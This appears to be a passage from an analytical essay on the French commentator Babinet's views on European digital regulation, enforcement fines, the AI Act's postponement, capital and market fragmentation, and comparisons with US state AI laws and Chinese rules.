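gain from the breach > probability of a fine × amount of the fine

If a practice earns €500 million and there is a one-in-five chance that a regulator will punish it, the fine must exceed €2.5 billion to deter the company. If the regulator caught every offender, a fine of just over €500 million would be enough. A company with €100 billion in turnover can already be fined up to €6 billion under the DSA, so the legal maximum is high enough in this example. How often regulators punish breaches and how close their fines come to the maximum matter more.

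His own example was cookie banners. Companies appear to respect the rule on consent, he said, but get around it by making it much easier to accept cookies than to refuse them. The CNIL had fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for this in January 2022. In September 2025, three months after the hearing, it fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million over cookies and advertising. This was Google's third CNIL fine over cookies since December 2020, and each was larger than the last, which is some evidence for Babinet's view that the earlier amounts did not deter.

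Babinet also wanted judges to increase the fine when a company appeals and loses, so that paying good lawyers to delay a case would no longer be worthwhile. European judges can already raise fines under both the DSA and the AI Act. Doing so routinely would be dangerous, though, because it might scare companies, especially small ones, out of using a reasonable defence.

Sophia Chikirou, a left-wing member of the committee, suggested that websites should need prior authorisation, as broadcasters do. Babinet answered that the GDPR and the DSA already served as charters and needed better enforcement, but that overly strict rules could lead to censorship.

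### Lighter rules and firmer enforcement

In 2023 Babinet signed a letter against heavy rules for AI models, and at a hearing in 2025 he asked for coercion against platforms. These positions are compatible. The letter was about a draft law on a new technology whose harms were still uncertain and whose European developers were small. At the hearing he was talking mostly about laws already in force and rich companies whose harms he considered proven. One can also want few rules but strict enforcement, and the letter's signatories asked for enforcement of the requirements they accepted.

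He had also changed his mind about social networks. He began his testimony by admitting an "erreur de jugement" (error of judgement), having long believed that the internet would strengthen democracy. This shift probably explains his tone in 2025 better than any change in his views on AI.

The two texts are still in tension, because broad principles and heavy fines work badly together. If a law requires only that a developer take care, and a breach can cost 3% of turnover, the developer has to guess what care means. A large company can hire lawyers to interpret the law. A small one will either overspend or stay out of the market, as Babinet thinks happened with the GDPR. Detailed guidance reduces the problem, but somebody has to write it before the duties begin.

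The AI Act's high-risk rules ran into this difficulty in 2025. In early June, around the time of the hearing, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen declined to rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late, according to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*. About fifty companies then asked for a two-year pause, including Airbus and Carrefour, which had also signed the 2023 letter. According to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*, the Commission refused and insisted on the legal deadlines. But that November it proposed a delay of its own. By then France had joined Germany in asking for a one-year freeze on the high-risk duties. The French minister cited legal uncertainty and companies' need for time to adapt, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*.

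CEPA's *The Washington Effect* raises the possibility that American deregulation prompted the calls for delay, and also mentions that the new Commission had promised to simplify its rules. American pressure may have contributed, but the missing standards and the demands from Paris and Berlin are enough to explain the postponement.

Babinet does not appear to have commented publicly on the postponement, either when the Commission proposed it or when it became law in 2026. His criticism of the GDPR would give him a reason to support it, since small firms would otherwise have had to comply without knowing what the standards required. He might be less pleased with the other half of the legislative package, which reopens the GDPR, because he had called the GDPR's fundamentals good and the French Sénat warned that the changes would reduce the protection of digital rights.

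## Europe compared with the United States and China

Babinet sees regulation as only one reason for Europe's weakness in digital technology. At the June 2025 hearing, Guillaume Bigot, a member of the Rassemblement National, asked why France had resigned itself to American "colonisation" of its internet and how it could build its own platforms. Babinet answered that it was too late to copy the existing ones, and gave the example of Qwant, a French search engine that had failed to catch up with Google. He thought AI might produce new kinds of social network, which could give French or European companies an opening, but said Europe lacked the capital and the single market it would need to take advantage of this.

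### Capital

According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Babinet said that technology investments had grown from tens of millions to tens of billions of dollars. He said that about a thousand venture capital funds in the United States had closed in 2024, and that funds big enough to finance a company like OpenAI were replacing them. He concluded that Europe should unify its capital markets and consider funded pensions.

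In France, today's workers pay most of the pensions of today's retirees, so little money is left over to invest. In a funded system, workers' contributions go into a fund that invests them for decades and can risk a small share on start-ups. One percent of a €1 trillion fund is €10 billion. Unified capital markets would make it easier for a fund in Munich to back a company in Lyon, because the fund would no longer have to learn each country's insolvency law and tax procedure.

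The gap in funding is large. Club Choiseul Innovation cites Stanford University figures for private investment in AI from 2013 to 2022. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other two.

| Country | Private AI investment | New AI companies funded | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $248.9 billion | 4,643 | $54 million |
| China | $95.1 billion | 1,337 | $71 million |
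| United Kingdom | $18.2 billion | 630 | $29 million |
| Germany | $7.0 billion | 245 | $29 million |
| France | $6.6 billion | 338 | $20 million |

The AI Act cannot have caused this gap, since the Commission proposed it only in April 2021 and nobody had to comply before 2025. Capital also seems to matter independently of rules and market size. The United Kingdom has about as many people as France and followed EU law until the end of 2020, but its AI companies raised almost three times as much as French ones. Its large pension funds may explain part of the difference, but working in English may also have helped.

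Club Choiseul Innovation's note also gives the pension argument some support, since large institutional investors supply 14% of venture capital in Europe, compared with 35% in the United States. However, the Netherlands has some of the world's largest pension funds relative to its economy and still is not among the top fifteen countries for AI investment. It is a small country, so this is weak evidence, but pension funds can evidently invest elsewhere. The largest investments need not come from pensions either. The Japanese group SoftBank led the $40 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in March 2025. Changing pension systems would also be expensive for France, because one generation of workers would have to pay for its parents' pensions while saving for its own.

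Babinet's general view has academic support. In *Europe, Chine, États‑Unis*, Wu (2026) cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's argument that excessive regulation alone cannot explain Europe's weaker position. Bradford also points to capital markets, market size, the mobility of talent and the environment for entrepreneurs.

### The home market

Babinet told the committee that American companies start with 320 million consumers under a single set of rules, whereas each EU member can add its own laws. His example was Doctolib, a French service for booking medical appointments. After winning a significant share of the French market, it had to start from zero in Germany, and would have to do so again in every other country. He said an American start-up immediately has a market six times larger.

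The United States has about five times as many people as France, so an estimate of six times is a little high. The EU has about 450 million people, more than either country, so Europe's problem is division rather than size.

Doctolib is a good example of that division but weak evidence about internet law, because each EU country organises its own health care, with its own insurance system and medical software. The EU treaties leave this to national governments. An American booking service faces a milder version of the same problem, because states license doctors and regulate much of health insurance. The AI Act did not create these differences and does not remove them.

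Babinet added that the countries that succeed on the internet either look for all their customers abroad, like Israel, or have a large enough home market, like China. By this reasoning, France is at a disadvantage because it falls in between. A French start-up can spend years serving French customers without becoming big enough to compete with an American one, while an Israeli founder has to think about foreign customers from the first day. But Israel is also a counterexample to his claim that a large unified home market is essential, and a French founder could copy the Israeli approach without waiting for Europe to reform.

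Babinet's own earlier writing shows that size does not fully explain China's success either. In *Seen in China*, a series for the Institut Montaigne, Babinet (2019) advised visitors to install a VPN if they wanted to keep using Google. Chinese companies therefore had a large market mostly protected from some of their strongest competitors. In a later article in the series, he reported that more than half of the $71 billion invested in the country's digital economy in 2018 was state or semi-public money.

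### Can American states legislate on the internet?

Babinet wrongly said, as part of his claim about uniform American rules, that in 1993 Al Gore introduced a ban on states legislating about the internet.

The closest law from that year concerns mobile phones. *Title 47—Telecommunications* of the U.S. Code bars states from regulating which companies enter the mobile market or what they charge. According to a federal appeals court ruling on FindLaw, this provision comes from the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993. Gore, then vice-president, cast the deciding Senate vote for that act, so Babinet may have been thinking of this provision. However, it does not stop states from regulating websites or software.

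Congress later restricted state internet laws on particular subjects. Section 230, adopted in 1996, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. *The Preemption Predicament* quotes its declared policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". This is a statement of policy, although it sounds close to Babinet's ban, and the Congressional Research Service points out that states can enforce any law consistent with Section 230. According to Linebaugh and Holmes (2025) in *Stepping In*, the federal regulator's power to override the states is uncertain even for broadband. The Minnesota House Research Department describes the result as a patchwork of state laws. For example, California has had a general privacy law since 2020, and about twenty states now have one, but Congress has never passed an equivalent.

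US states have also legislated on AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois has passed a comparable law, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

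Federal politicians have repeatedly debated whether to override state AI laws. On 22 May 2025, less than two weeks before Babinet spoke, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This ban would have been unnecessary if states had already lost the power to legislate in 1993. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced three major bills on advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), none had become law and none would override stronger state laws.

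These three state laws bind only a few very large developers, so most American start-ups can ignore them. But a start-up selling a CV-screening tool has to consider other local rules. New York City forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in hiring since January 2026. American start-ups do have easier access to capital, and their home market has one main language. Babinet's comparison would be sounder if it relied on these advantages instead of the claim about uniform law.

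### One AI Act for 450 million people

Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs and migration, made the opposite comparison at a conference in San Francisco in April 2026. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*, he said Europe has "one AI Act for 450 million people", whereas the United States has no federal law for its 340 million people and leaves regulation to the states. He found this surprising and said he was "flattered" that SB 53 resembled the European law. He thinks common rules give businesses security, but that Europe could learn from American flexibility.

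Brunner is right about the text of the AI Act. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, so companies don't need to read twenty-seven versions of it. But national authorities still supervise most AI systems, and they may apply the Act differently, as Babinet complains Ireland and France do with the GDPR. Brunner's claim of certainty was also badly timed. Five months earlier, the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and companies preparing for August 2026 did not yet know whether legislators would agree.

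Brunner and Babinet were partly talking about different things. Brunner was defending a common AI law, while Babinet was describing everything a start-up has to deal with when it crosses a border. A company selling AI software to hospitals could follow one AI Act and still face twenty-seven health systems. The Act may help such a company a little by preventing governments from adding conflicting AI rules, but it cannot create a single European market for the company's software.

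### Competition, chips and specialisation

According to the OFCE summary of the February 2024 seminar, Babinet said that competition authorities could not take on the largest companies without political support, and that Europe would have to accept a clash with the Americans. He wanted a European Commission with enough political vision to defend its competition policy.

He was much less ambitious about industry. He said it was unrealistic to tell Europeans that they would make chips again, because Airbus was the only success that European industrial plans had produced in seventy years. This is an exaggeration, since the Ariane rocket was also a success for a long time, and Vincent Champain reminded the 2025 hearing of GSM, the European mobile phone standard that the rest of the world adopted. Europe also already makes many chips for cars and factories.

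Babinet's scepticism looks better founded on the EU's chip targets. The EU wants to make 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in April 2025 that the Commission's own forecast was 11.7%. Intel cancelled a planned €30 billion factory in Germany that July.

Babinet preferred countries to specialise, and he thought Europe could do so by combining AI with environmental services. For example, he expected a significant part of steelmakers' value in 2030 to come from recycling, which would require them to track the metal through its whole life. The data for this is scattered among many companies, and he argued that AI could join it together. In Dunkirk, a centre of heavy industry, he saw connecting the companies' data as the main task.

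David Forest replied that different laws may govern each set of data, and that tracking carbon emissions could expose business secrets. This is a serious obstacle, since a steelmaker has little reason to show its suppliers' data to a rival. The AI Act would be a smaller obstacle, because it would normally impose no duties on software that tracks scrap steel, though a safety component in a water or electricity network would count as high-risk.

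Specialisation also makes a clash with the United States more dangerous. If Europe buys its advanced chips from American companies, the American government can threaten to restrict supplies. Ifri (2026), a French foreign policy institute, lists export controls among the threats Washington has used in its campaign against European digital rules. Europe has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs. Babinet's preference for specialisation is therefore reasonable, but he did not explain how Europe should protect itself if the clash he accepted led to a cut in supplies.

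At the seminar, Maxence Brischoux concluded instead that European digital sovereignty had failed and that France should aim to integrate well with the United States. Babinet shared some of his doubts about industrial policy but wanted Europe to keep fighting over competition.

### The transatlantic framework

Seven months before the seminar, Babinet had signed a letter asking for cooperation with the Americans. In the English text, *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the signatories called a transatlantic framework "a priority" and a prerequisite for credible safeguards. They wanted the EU to use the opportunity to create "a legally binding level playing field". The German version, *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission* (2023), adds healthy transatlantic competition as a second reason. (It is also weaker on safety tests, which it says must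 be examined, where the English has "enforced".)

The AI Act already treats American and European developers alike when they sell in Europe. But an American start-up can grow at home first and comply with European law later, while a French one must comply from its first domestic customer. Common rules would reduce this disadvantage, which is probably the best argument for the signatories' demand. Calling them a prerequisite goes too far, however, because a European safety test can find a dangerous fault even if the United States doesn't require it.

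The demand is compatible in principle with Babinet's later call for a clash. Two governments can agree on how to test AI models while disagreeing about monopolies, and he told the seminar that the new world still needed international cooperation. But the same governments negotiate on both subjects, and a dispute over one can block the other. The nearest thing to the framework is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU and the United States both signed in September 2024. It binds countries that ratify it but lets them decide how to deal with private companies. The United States has not ratified it. Common duties for developers look unlikely while Congress has not adopted any.

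### China's rules and Babinet's silence on them

China has no general AI law like the European one. It regulates particular technologies and uses, as DG Trésor, the French Treasury, explains in a note. Since 2021 it has adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Wu notes that these rules place obligations directly on providers, including registering algorithms and labelling AI-generated content.

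A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent output that the authorities prohibit, including content that threatens the state. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The generative AI rules do not cover a company that uses the same model only internally. China regulates political content much more closely than Europe does. According to Wu, its rules developed gradually, and academics, journalists and technology companies also helped to shape them.

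Babinet's most detailed remarks on Chinese regulation come from his 2019 series, before any of these AI rules existed. He wrote that Chinese start-ups faced many more constraints than Westerners believed, to protect privacy, consumers and platform workers as well as to enforce censorship. Medical start-ups, for example, needed the health ministry's permission before any experiment. Senior Communist Party officials told him that the GDPR ignored the burden on companies, especially small ones. He made much the same criticism in 2024.

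Babinet called China's limits on freedom undeniable, but he also reported that the academics he met supported social rating and that some thought China should plan data rules similar to Europe's. China adopted a general law on personal data in 2021.

Babinet does not appear to have commented publicly on the later rules for AI providers. At the 2025 hearing, he mentioned China only as a country with a large enough market.
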